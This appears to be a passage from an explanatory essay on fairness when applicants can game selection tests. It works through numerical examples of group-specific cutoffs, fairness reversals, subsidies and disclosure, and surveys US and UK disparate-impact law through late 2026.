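| Complaint | Measure | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.75 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | B's rate divided by A's | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| False rejections | Qualified members of B rejected | 0% | 15% | 30% | 0.60 |
| False acceptances | Unqualified members of A accepted | 30% | 15% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Predictive parity | Accepted members of A who are qualified (B: 100%) | 77% | 87% | 100% | 0.75 |
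| Burden | Gap between the groups | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Desert | Loss weighted by skill | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.675 |
| Individual fairness | Jump between similar applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The choice should depend on what the decision is for. If the test licenses surgeons, a wrongful acceptance can kill patients, which is a strong reason to choose 0.75. A wrongful acceptance does little harm on an introductory course with spare places, so 0.60 looks better there.

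### One rule for everyone

A defender of the single cutoff can reply that it already treats people equally. The college announces the same cutoff to everyone and ignores group membership, whereas any correction by group would treat two applicants with the same score differently. Group membership is also a crude measure of disadvantage, since a lower cutoff for B would not help a poor member of A.

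But the rule is equal only in terms of submitted scores. The college wants skill, and a score cutoff of 0.70 requires a skill level of 0.45 from A and 0.60 from B. The objection is stronger against some remedies than against the complaint itself.

### If preparation teaches something

Another defence is that preparing for a test is work and often teaches something, so candidates who do it deserve their places. Suppose that half of every point gained in the running example were real learning. A member of A who starts with a skill of 0.45 and works up to a score of 0.70 would then finish with a skill of 0.575, and be qualified. The college's most accurate cutoff would be 0.625, which would wrongly reject 2.5% of B and cause no other mistakes. With pure gaming, the college's mistakes in the two groups add up to at least 15%.

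It would still accept 62.5% of A and only 47.5% of B. The defence therefore addresses most of the complaint about errors but not the complaint about acceptance rates. It also does not address the complaint about burden, because learning is also harder for members of B.

Candidates can often choose between learning and gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this choice. Gaming costs less, but learning tends to raise the score more and also makes the candidate qualified. In the paper's lending simulations, acceptance is worth 1 and scores run from 0 to 1. Gaming costs 0.2 and raises the score by between 0.07 and 0.45, while learning costs 0.3 and raises an unqualified borrower's score by between 0.45 and 0.85. The paper bases these ranges on reports that genuine improvement, such as repaying on time, adds 45 to 85 points to a US credit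 score, and that gaming, such as paying to share a stranger's good credit history, adds 7 to 45.

An unqualified borrower who is 0.05 below the cutoff is certain to reach it by gaming, so they have no reason to make the greater effort to learn. One who is 0.40 below has only about an 11% chance of reaching it by gaming but is certain to reach it by learning, so they learn. Lowering the cutoff can therefore turn learners into gamers.

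Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that fairness constraints can have this effect. If a constraint leads the lender to raise A's cutoff and lower B's, then under certain conditions on the cutoffs and scores, members of A improve more and members of B improve less. In simulations based on the credit scores of white and Black Americans, this happened when the lender ignored how borrowers would respond. A lender who anticipated this lowered the cutoff for Black borrowers only modestly and largely preserved their incentive to improve.

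This is a reason to be cautious about lower cutoffs, but the model assumes that everyone can afford either option and that both groups face the same costs. If some people can't afford to reach a high cutoff, it won't motivate them.

### When the rule changes who is qualified

Real improvement also affects a well-known conflict between fairness criteria. In 2016 and 2017, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that, except in special cases, a decision-maker can't achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity when groups contain different shares of qualified people. They treated those shares as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* shows that the conflict can disappear if people can choose whether to become qualified.

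In that model, a person becomes qualified if the cost of doing so is at most $r(T - F)$, where $r$ is the value of acceptance, $T$ is the chance of acceptance for a qualified person and $F$ is the chance for an unqualified one. Suppose $T$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.3 in both groups, so error rates are equal. Costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, but the average is 0 in A and 1 in B. (A negative cost means that someone would become qualified even if acceptance had no value.) If $r$ is 1 for everyone, 69% of A and 31% of B become qualified. Among those accepted, 86% of A and 54% of B are qualified, so predictive parity fails.

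The decision-maker can fix this by making acceptance worth 3 to members of B, perhaps through larger scholarships. Then 69% of each group become qualified and both criteria hold, but the same decision has different consequences for the two groups. The paper proves that when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, such unequal stakes are unavoidable under any informative rule with equal error rates. It compares these stakes to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income.

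Pure gaming can't resolve the conflict this way, because it leaves the shares of qualified people unchanged. The running example doesn't have this conflict, since half of each group is qualified. Separate cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.60 would give both equal error rates and predictive parity, and the only obstacle is the requirement to use a single cutoff.

### The test as a record of earlier inequality

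Test scores mostly reflect earlier inequality, as a defender of the tests can argue. Most of the income gap in scores is probably a gap in preparation, which a college would not close by dropping the test. But a small advantage from retaking or coaching can still decide whether an applicant near a cutoff is admitted.

If the test were perfectly accurate, however, there would be no errors to complain about, and more members of the advantaged group would deserve to be accepted because more of them would be skilled. The remaining complaint would be that candidates had unequal chances to become skilled. No change to the test can answer that complaint, and it is harder to make against a lender, who had no part in anyone's schooling, than against a state that runs both schools and universities.

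### Disparate impact in US employment law

Courts have faced these arguments since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could defend such a practice only by showing that it was related to job performance.

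Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A disparate-impact case now has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

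Suppose an employer uses a cutoff of 0.70 and A and B are racial groups. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.73, below the four-fifths mark. The test predicts skill, so the employer has a good defence at the second step. The worker might then propose a cutoff of 0.60, which produces no more mistakes in total if the groups are the same size. But that raises the ratio only to 0.77, and an employer who fears bad hires would deny that the lower cutoff is equally effective.

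A test that nobody could game would be a better alternative. With a cutoff of 0.50, it would accept half of each group without error. The employer could still object to its cost, because the Supreme Court said in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) that cost is relevant to whether an alternative is equally effective.

A case therefore usually starts with unequal acceptance rates, and errors matter mainly to the employer's defence and the search for alternatives. Burden hardly counts, since a member of B who gets the job after spending its full value on preparation has no obvious claim, and people discouraged from applying don't appear in an ordinary comparison of applicants. The doctrine also has no general rule that the more skilled applicant must win or that similar applicants must get the same result.

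### Adjusting scores and discarding results

The 1991 amendments also bar employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which public employment offices ranked test-takers only against others of their own race. The ban rules out the most direct correction in the running example. If A and B are racial groups, an employer can't use cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.60, even though they would require the same skill from everyone.

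Employers can't freely discard a test with unequal results either. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It held that before taking such a race-based step, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, and that New Haven had none.

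Access to preparation was part of the dispute. Some firefighters had complained that a full set of study materials cost about $500. The Court stressed that many candidates had studied for months at considerable personal expense. They were responding to an announced rule that the city then abandoned. The ruling gives employers a reason to deal with unequal access before a test takes place, and the Court said that they may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity when designing a test.

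### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has been applying it unconstitutionally. It argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits.

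The opinion narrows employers' liability at every step of a case. Workers must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, so employers are not liable for inequality that arose elsewhere. Aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job. A proposed alternative must work just as well, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Under this reading, an employer would rarely have to show that its test measured skill rather than coaching. The EEOC's existing guidelines list 34 essential items for documenting a study of whether test scores predict job performance, but the opinion calls those requirements unlawful.

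*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's view that disparate impact is a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. The Office notes that Duke Power introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, and wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

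The opinion is the administration's view, and courts need not follow it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still be liable because the opinion lacks the force of law. Private lawsuits and state-law claims also remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

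The EEOC has nevertheless changed course. On June 30, 2026, it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The proposed withdrawal of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule is part of the same shift. Littler (2026) counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues of all kinds in the year to September 2026, roughly as many as the year before, but describes a general decline.

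Private litigants have meanwhile challenged AI hiring tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job-seeker alleges that Workday's screening software helped to reject him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, reasoning that a software company can act as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025, the court allowed him to pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Those claims rest on a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion.

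### Whether the law protects the poor

Title VII doesn't list wealth or access to test preparation as protected grounds, so a white applicant who can't afford coaching has no disparate-impact claim on that basis. A Black applicant in the same position has a claim only if the practice disadvantages Black applicants as a group. Disparate-impact law therefore covers unequal manipulation costs only when they differ by race, sex or another protected trait.

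The same gap leaves employers some freedom. The ban on adjusting scores doesn't mention poverty, so by its terms it doesn't prevent an employer from making allowances for applicants' financial means. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral measure intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Under that view, free preparation for poor applicants would be safest if the employer offered it because they were poor.

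College applicants have weaker protection than job applicants. Title VI of the same 1964 Act covers institutions that receive federal money, but individuals have not been able to sue under it over disparate impact since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations. A college with an acceptance ratio of 0.73 would therefore face less legal risk than an employer with the same ratio.

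Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. An employer whose rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, only to show that the test put the group, and them individually, at a disadvantage. Candidates therefore don't have to establish whether bias, coaching or earlier schooling produced the gap, though an employer can still justify the test.

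Wealth and social class aren't protected characteristics in Britain either. However, the Act contains a separate duty for public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021, but it doesn't give rejected candidates a right to sue for damages.

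## Fairness constraints and separate cutoffs

The most direct way to correct for groups' unequal ability to manipulate their scores is to set a separate cutoff for each group. In the running example, members of A can add up to 0.25 to their scores and members of B up to 0.10. A college that requires 0.75 from A and 0.60 from B therefore admits exactly those with a skill of at least 0.5. Half of each group gets in, and the college makes no mistakes. The burden of preventing manipulation is 0.25 on A and 0.10 on B, so it now falls more heavily on the group that can manipulate more easily.

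Separate cutoffs can also correct for a biased test. If the test understates the skill of everyone in B by 0.1, the college lowers B's cutoff by another 0.1, to 0.50, and again judges everyone correctly. This works only if the test is wrong by the same known amount for the whole group. If B's scores are merely noisier, no cutoff can recover the missing information.

To set separate cutoffs, the college must see which group each applicant belongs to, know how much each group can add to its scores, and have legal permission to treat the groups differently, which US employers lack for race and sex. Any error in its estimate of how much a group can add shifts that group's cutoff by the same amount. If members of B can add 0.10 but the college thinks they can add 0.15, it sets their cutoff at 0.65 and rejects a tenth of B's qualified members.

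Group membership also has to be hard to fake. A member of A who poses as a member of B faces a cutoff of 0.60, which they can reach from a skill of 0.35. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, simulated candidates who could lie about their group when the rule used it. The gap between the groups changed abruptly when lying became feasible.

Even when everyone reports their group honestly, some people differ from their group's average. A poor member of A who faces B's costs needs a skill of 0.65 to reach a cutoff of 0.75, but would have needed only 0.60 under a single cutoff of 0.70. A well-off member of B who can add 0.25 gets in with a skill of 0.35. Basing each person's cutoff on their own costs would avoid both mistakes, but a college can rarely observe those costs.

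### When a fair rule ignores manipulation

Many methods avoid separate cutoffs by using group membership only while choosing the rule. The designer chooses the most accurate rule that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, and the college then applies that rule to everyone. This doesn't help in the running example, because the acceptance rates differ by 15 percentage points at any single cutoff unless the college admits nearly everyone or nearly no one. A constraint can do more when the groups' honest scores are distributed differently, or when the college can change the weights of several features.

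A fairness constraint can also backfire. Estornell and colleagues compare a conventional rule, chosen only for accuracy, with a fair rule, chosen under such a constraint. The designer chooses both as if nobody would manipulate. When candidates do manipulate, the fair rule can produce a larger gap between groups than the conventional rule, which they call a fairness reversal.

An invented example shows how this happens. Two groups of equal size have different honest scores, and anyone with an honest score of at least 0.6 is qualified. A's scores cluster towards the top of the scale, so the share of A with a score of at least $s$ is $1 - s^2$. B's cluster towards the bottom, and the corresponding share is $(1 - s)^2$. If nobody manipulates, the gap in acceptance rates at a cutoff of $s$ is

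$$(1 - s^2) - (1 - s)^2 = 2s(1 - s),$$

which is largest at 0.5. Both groups have the same manipulation costs, as in the model that Estornell and colleagues use.

The conventional cutoff is 0.60, which accepts 64% of A and 16% of B, a gap of 48 points. Suppose the designer has to reduce the gap to 32 points. A cutoff of either 0.20 or 0.80 would do it. The designer would misjudge 40% of all applicants at 0.20 but only 20% at 0.80, and so chooses 0.80, which accepts 36% of A and 4% of B. This fair rule accepts fewer applicants from both groups, but it narrows the gap because 28% of A and only 12% of B have scores between 0.60 and 0.80.

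The people who have just lost their places are close to the new cutoff, so they are the first to get back in by manipulating their scores. If everyone can add 0.20 to their score, all of them return, and the gap is 48 points again. If everyone can add more than that, the gap is larger under the fair rule than under the conventional rule, because the conventional rule then admits so many people that B has begun to catch up.

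| Most that anyone can add | Gap at 0.60 (conventional) | Gap at 0.80 (fair) | Misjudged at 0.60 | Misjudged at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 points | 32 points | 0% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 50 points | 42 points | 10% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 48 points | 48 points | 20% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 42 points | 50 points | 30% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 32 points | 48 points | 40% | 20% |

The fair rule also becomes the more accurate of the two once candidates can add more than 0.10, because a higher cutoff incidentally protects against manipulation. Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a single score, such accuracy reversals accompany fairness reversals, though not necessarily at the same level of manipulation.

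Lowering the cutoff to 0.20 would have avoided the reversal. Manipulation would then have narrowed the gap further, to 18 points if everyone could add 0.10 and to zero if everyone could add 0.20. But the lower cutoff would also have led to many more false acceptances.

### When reversals occur

Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a single score, some level of manipulation will cause a reversal if the fair cutoff is higher than the conventional one. This holds whether the constraint concerns acceptance rates among all candidates, the qualified or the unqualified. With several features, it holds under similar cost assumptions if the conventional rule accepts everyone the fair rule accepts. A reversal needs a moderate amount of manipulation, because the fair rule is fairer by design when there is none, and both rules accept everyone when manipulation is unlimited.

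The earlier *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains why a designer might choose the higher cutoff. This tends to happen when the advantaged group is overrepresented among candidates the conventional rule only just accepts, because rejecting them narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. In the invented example, A makes up half of all applicants but 60% of those who score 0.60.

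The 2023 experiments used five standard datasets covering income, crime in local communities, bar exam results, school maths grades and credit. Reversals were common but not universal. Three of the examples show the two ways of meeting a constraint. The table gives acceptance rates before any manipulation.

| Data | Group | Conventional rule | Fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men | 63% | 42% |
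| | Women | 45% | 39% |
| Community crime | White | 84% | 62% |
| | Non-white | 26% | 23% |
| Bar exam | White | 64% | 62% |
| | Non-white | 35% | 51% |

On the income and crime data, the fair rule accepted fewer people from both groups, which led to reversals. On the bar exam data, it mostly accepted more non-white students, and it remained the fairer rule across a broad range of manipulation budgets. But in the 2021 experiments, which used more features, reversals were common on the bar exam data too, so the type of data alone does not determine whether they occur. Reversals were infrequent on reoffending data when the rule combined several features, partly because the features that best predicted reoffending were less closely tied to race.

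Nobody measured what manipulation would cost the people in these datasets. Estornell and colleagues set the cost equal to the distance between a person's true and reported features, and gave both groups the same budget. The reversals they found therefore don't depend on unequal manipulation costs.

They also do not show that a fairness constraint must backfire when the designer anticipates manipulation. In the invented example, a college that knew everyone could add 0.30 would set the most accurate cutoff at 0.90, which would judge everyone correctly and leave a gap of 48 points. To reduce the gap to 32 points after manipulation, it could set a cutoff of 1.10 if the scale went that high, or 0.50 if it preferred to admit more people. Either cutoff would be less accurate than 0.90 but would produce the gap the college intended.

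### How constraints change the incentive to manipulate

A fairness constraint moves the cutoffs, which can change how many people find manipulation worthwhile. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, study a decision-maker who can set a separate cutoff for each group but must equalise some statistic across the groups.

Manipulation in their model resembles paying someone else to sit an exam. An unqualified candidate pays a price and gets a score drawn at random from those of qualified candidates. The price differs from person to person but doesn't depend on how much the score improves. If acceptance is worth 1, a candidate facing a cutoff of $\theta$ pays whenever the price is at most

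$$\Delta(\theta) = \Pr(\text{score} \ge \theta \mid \text{qualified}) - \Pr(\text{score} \ge \theta \mid \text{unqualified}),$$

which is how much the impostor improves the chance of acceptance. This is small when the cutoff is so low that everyone passes, and also when it is so high that even the impostor would probably fail. Cheating is most attractive somewhere in between.

Suppose that, in both groups, qualified candidates score 60 on average and unqualified ones 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Using an impostor raises an unqualified candidate's chance of acceptance by 68 percentage points at a cutoff of 50, but by only 48 points at a cutoff of 40 or 60. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 68% of unqualified candidates cheat at a cutoff of 50, and 48% at a cutoff of 40 or 60.

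Suppose most of group A is qualified and most of group B is not, so a lender sets a cutoff of 40 for A and 60 for B. A regulator then requires the lender to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. Since qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the lender has to use the same cutoff for everyone. If it picks 50, cheating among the unqualified rises from 48% to 68% in both groups.

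If both cutoffs had instead started above 50, bringing them together would have encouraged cheating in the group whose cutoff fell and discouraged it in the other. Zhang and colleagues also find conditions under which a constraint discourages manipulation in both groups. Whether a fairness constraint encourages manipulation depends on how many people in each group are qualified, how large the groups are, and how much money or effort manipulation takes.

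The researchers applied the model to the US credit scores that Milli and colleagues had used. They had no real data on manipulation costs, so they drew the costs from assumed distributions. For Black and Hispanic borrowers, a fairness constraint could increase manipulation in both groups. For white and Asian borrowers, equalising overall acceptance rates and equalising acceptance rates among the creditworthy could have opposite effects.

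Anticipating manipulation also made a large difference, even without a fairness constraint. The gap in acceptance rates between creditworthy white and Black borrowers was 14 percentage points when the lender ignored manipulation and 36 points when it anticipated manipulation, although both groups had the same assumed costs of manipulation. (Both figures apply the cutoffs to scores before manipulation.) A lender who expects manipulation becomes more lenient towards a mostly creditworthy group, which has few unqualified members who might cheat, and stricter towards a group with fewer creditworthy members. A lender who deals only with manipulation may therefore widen the gap, which is a reason to consider fairness and robustness together.

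A lender who fails to anticipate manipulation can earn more under a fairness constraint. In one simulation with white and Asian borrowers, the constraint raised the lender's return on Asian borrowers from 0.181 to 0.201 and barely changed the return on white borrowers. As with the accuracy reversals, the constraint happened to move the cutoffs in a direction that limited the damage from manipulation.

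### Limiting the burden gap

Groups with equal acceptance rates can bear unequal burdens, because the rates measure how many people reach the cutoff but not how far the others fall short. Suppose half of the qualified members of each group already meet a cutoff, while the rest fall short by 0.30 in A and 0.60 in B. If raising a score by one unit costs 4, closing the shortfall would cost 1.2 in A and 2.4 in B. Both costs exceed the value of a place, which is 1, so only the half of each group's qualified members who already meet the cutoff get in. But the burden is 0.6 on A and 1.2 on B.

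*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) describes Keswani and Celis's (2023) method, which looks for the most accurate rule that keeps the burden gap below a chosen limit.

In the running example, the burden gap at a single cutoff $\sigma$ is $6(\sigma - 0.5)^2$, for cutoffs from 0.5 to 1. A limit of 0.06 on the gap therefore rules out every cutoff above 0.60. If the groups are the same size, this limit does not reduce accuracy, because the college misjudges 7.5% of applicants at any cutoff from 0.60 to 0.75. A tighter limit would reduce it. To halve the gap to 0.03, the college has to lower the cutoff to about 0.57, where it misjudges about 10.4% of applicants.

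The loss of accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups. If 60% of applicants belong to group A, the most accurate single cutoff is 0.75, which misjudges 6% of applicants, while a cutoff of 0.60 misjudges 9%.

Adding a limit on the burden gap to the two separate cutoffs would also make little sense, because it would introduce mistakes. The separate cutoffs judge everyone correctly, but they put a larger burden on A. To equalise the burdens, the college could raise B's cutoff to about 0.66 and reject qualified members of B, or lower A's to about 0.66 and admit unqualified members of A.

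The designer also has to know each group's manipulation costs, since burden is measured in those costs. If the designer believes that B's cost is 5 per unit when it is actually 10, the estimated gap at a cutoff of 0.60 is 0.01 instead of 0.06. The rule would then appear to satisfy a limit on the gap when the true gap is several times that limit.

### Protecting the group with the most errors

Diana and colleagues instead minimise the highest error rate of any group, an approach called minimax fairness. It doesn't require the groups to have equal error rates, so the designer has no reason to make the rule less accurate for one group just to match another.

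In the running example, the single cutoff that minimizes the larger of the two groups' error rates is 0.675, where both rates are 7.5%. The table below compares this cutoff with the other remedies when 60% of applicants belong to group A.

| Rule | Cutoff | All applicants misjudged | A wrongly accepted | B wrongly rejected | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single cutoff | 0.75 | 6% | 0% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.625 |
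| Minimax | 0.675 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Burden gap of at most 0.06 | 0.60 | 9% | 15% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Separate cutoffs | 0.75 for A, 0.60 for B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Minimax fairness protects a minority whose errors would otherwise count for little in the total, but it treats all errors alike. At a cutoff of 0.675, the two groups have the same error rate, yet every error in A admits someone who should have been rejected, and every error in B rejects someone who should have been admitted. Diana and colleagues suggest extending the method to specific kinds of error. A college that minimised the worst-off group's rate of false rejections could choose a cutoff of 0.60, where that rate is zero in both groups.

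Finding a minimax rule is harder with more features or groups. When costs are separable, Diana and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension per group, however complicated the rules may be, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of groups. For more general costs, they use an algorithm that repeatedly finds the rule with the lowest weighted error and adjusts the weights so that badly judged groups count for more. The final rule is a random choice among the rules found along the way, and the decision-maker reveals the choice before candidates respond. (Zuo and Khalili likewise extend their randomised rules to group criteria.)

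Diana and colleagues tested the general method on data about community crime, reoffending, credit and heart failure. They defined the cost of manipulation as the distance a person's features moved, divided by a budget they assigned to each group. They compared their method with a minimax rule that ignored manipulation and with one that raised the cutoff by the average budget.

When all groups had the same budget, ignoring manipulation was clearly the worst approach, but raising the bar by the average was nearly as good as the new method on three of the four datasets. The new method's advantage grew as the budgets became more unequal. Diana and colleagues report the largest differences in tests where smaller groups had larger budgets. At the highest budgets in those tests, the error rate of the worst-off group was about 2.2 times as high with the simple adjustment as with the new method on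 the heart data, 1.4 times on the credit data and 1.2 times on the reoffending data. Their method also did better in the more familiar case, where minorities have smaller budgets.

These tests show that the algorithm can use information about unequal budgets, but not that a college or lender could obtain it. The algorithm received the correct costs for each group and features that supposedly predated any manipulation. Heart patients also have no obvious reason to game a prediction of their survival, so that dataset only supplied realistic numbers for a hypothetical case of manipulation.

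*Fair Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) observes that research on fair strategic classification has mostly assumed that costs are fixed and known. It proposes a method that limits the gap in acceptance rates while allowing for costs that are uncertain and change in response to earlier decisions.

### Whether to disclose the constraint

A decision-maker who adopts a fairness constraint also has to decide whether to tell candidates about it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that both options are harmful. If the constraint is public, advantaged candidates can use it to plan their manipulation, which may cause a fairness reversal. If it is secret, candidates adapt to the wrong selection rule, and the decision-maker rejects a larger number of qualified people.

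The running example shows how secrecy can do this. Suppose the college uses cutoffs of 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B but tells nobody, and all applicants believe there is a single cutoff of 0.675. Qualified members of B with a skill below 0.575 think they can't afford to reach 0.675, so they don't try, although they would have got in by raising their scores to 0.60. Members of A with a skill from 0.425 to 0.675 spend money to reach 0.675 and are rejected. Those between 0.675 and 0.75 are also rejected, because they think their honest scores are good enough. In total, the college rejects 15% of the qualified members of B and half of the qualified members of A. It would have made no mistakes if it had published both cutoffs.

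This example also raises a doubt about the other half of the dilemma, since publishing the cutoffs does no harm here. That is because the college chose them with manipulation in mind, whereas the reversals that Estornell and colleagues found came from rules whose designers had ignored it. Decision-makers may therefore be able to plan for manipulation better instead of keeping their rules secret, at least when they know the costs of manipulation.

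Lv and colleagues propose a compromise in which the decision-maker publishes a list of possible constraints but not which of them it uses. The list in their experiments contains equal acceptance rates, equal error rates, predictive parity and no constraint at all. Candidates begin with a belief about how likely each one is, choose the manipulation that seems best on average, and learn from the result. After a decision $y$ on submitted features $x'$, a candidate updates the belief $b(m)$ in each possible constraint $m$ according to

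$$b_{\text{new}}(m) \propto b(m)\,\big[\Pr\nolimits_m(y \mid x')\big]^{\eta},$$

where $\Pr_m(y \mid x')$ is the probability of that decision under constraint $m$, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the candidate learns. Suppose a candidate initially gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 25% and is then accepted. If acceptance had a probability of 0.8 under equal acceptance rates and 0.4 under each of the others, then with $\eta = 1$ the candidate's belief in equal acceptance rates rises to 40%.

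The experiments used data on credit-card default, income and diabetes, plus simulated mobile payments, with up to 40 rounds of applications. Lv and colleagues report smaller gaps in acceptance rates than under full disclosure, with at least as many qualified people accepted, and often more. Here too, they assumed the manipulation costs, using a distance measure that accounts for how features vary together.

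In their tests of different learning speeds, candidates who learned more about the real constraint were more successful, but the gap in acceptance rates between groups also widened. At the slowest speed, the gap grew from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573. At the fastest speed, both figures were higher throughout and ended at 0.196 and 0.597.

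Lv and colleagues prove that candidates eventually learn the true constraint if the possible constraints lead to distinguishable decisions. Partial disclosure should therefore become much like full disclosure in the long run, and any advantage it has must come mainly while candidates are still learning. Few people apply to the same college 40 times, but a private admissions consultant may see hundreds of decisions, so the consultant's clients could learn the constraint long before other applicants do. The experiments don't include this unequal access to information, which would probably favour A.

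Withholding information can also equalise groups by making both worse off. In the model by Avasarala and colleagues, where applicants take a noisy estimate of the scoring rule at face value, each group's net benefit is highest when the rule is fully public. With their example's true weights of 1 and 0.5, the formulas give net benefits under full disclosure of 0.375 for the low-cost group and 0.167 for the disadvantaged, high-cost group. Adding enough noise to close the gap reduces both to 0.034, so the high-cost group loses about four-fifths of its benefit.

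## Equalising the means: subsidies, free preparation and AI rewriting for all

A college that can't use separate cutoffs could try to make manipulation cost the same for everyone. In the running example, raising a score costs 4 per unit in group A and 10 in group B. If a subsidy brought B's cost down to 4, both groups could add 0.25 to their scores, and a single cutoff of 0.75 would admit exactly those with a skill of at least 0.5. The burden would be 0.25 on both groups. A subsidy of this size would not correct a biased test, though, because members of B would still start from honest scores that are too low.

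Closing the whole gap is expensive, so a college is more likely to pay part of the cost. It may then change its cutoff, and members of B can lose more from the new cutoff than they gain from the subsidy.

### When a subsidy hurts the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues model a college that pays a fixed share of every B candidate's manipulation costs. The college chooses this share and the cutoff together to minimise its mistakes plus a penalty for the money it spends. They prove that the subsidy can make some candidates in both groups worse off and benefit only the college.

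In their main example, the groups are of equal size, honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both kinds of error count the same. A unit of subsidy counts three-quarters as much as a mistake. Members of A are qualified from an honest score of 0.4 and members of B from 0.3, so the test understates B's skill. The running costs of reaching a score $x$ are

$$c_A(x) = 8\sqrt{x} + x, \qquad c_B(x) = 12\sqrt{x}.$$

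Without subsidies, the college chooses a cutoff of about 0.398, which is perfect for B. With subsidies, it has B candidates pay 0.558 of their costs, pays the rest itself, and raises the cutoff to about 0.546, which is perfect for A. The costs in the last three rows follow from the formula for $c_B$.

| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified members of A accepted | Honest scores from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
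| Qualified members of B rejected | None | Honest scores from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| What B pays from an honest score of 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| What B pays from an honest score of 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |
| What B pays from an honest score of 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |

Without a subsidy, the two ends of the college's range of cutoffs are almost equally good. A cutoff of 0.398 wrongly accepts 12.8% of A, and a cutoff of 0.546 wrongly rejects 13.0% of B. A subsidy for B reduces only the wrongful rejections, to 4.8% of B, so the college chooses the higher cutoff. Its total penalty falls by about 18%, even including its spending on the subsidy.

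Accepted members of B pay more because the higher cutoff adds more to their costs than the subsidy takes off. A candidate with an honest score of 0.40 used to get in without spending anything. The same candidate must now reach 0.546, which costs 1.28, of which the college pays 0.57 and the candidate 0.71. Members of A also lose, since those who were wrongly accepted no longer get in and others have to raise their scores further without a subsidy.

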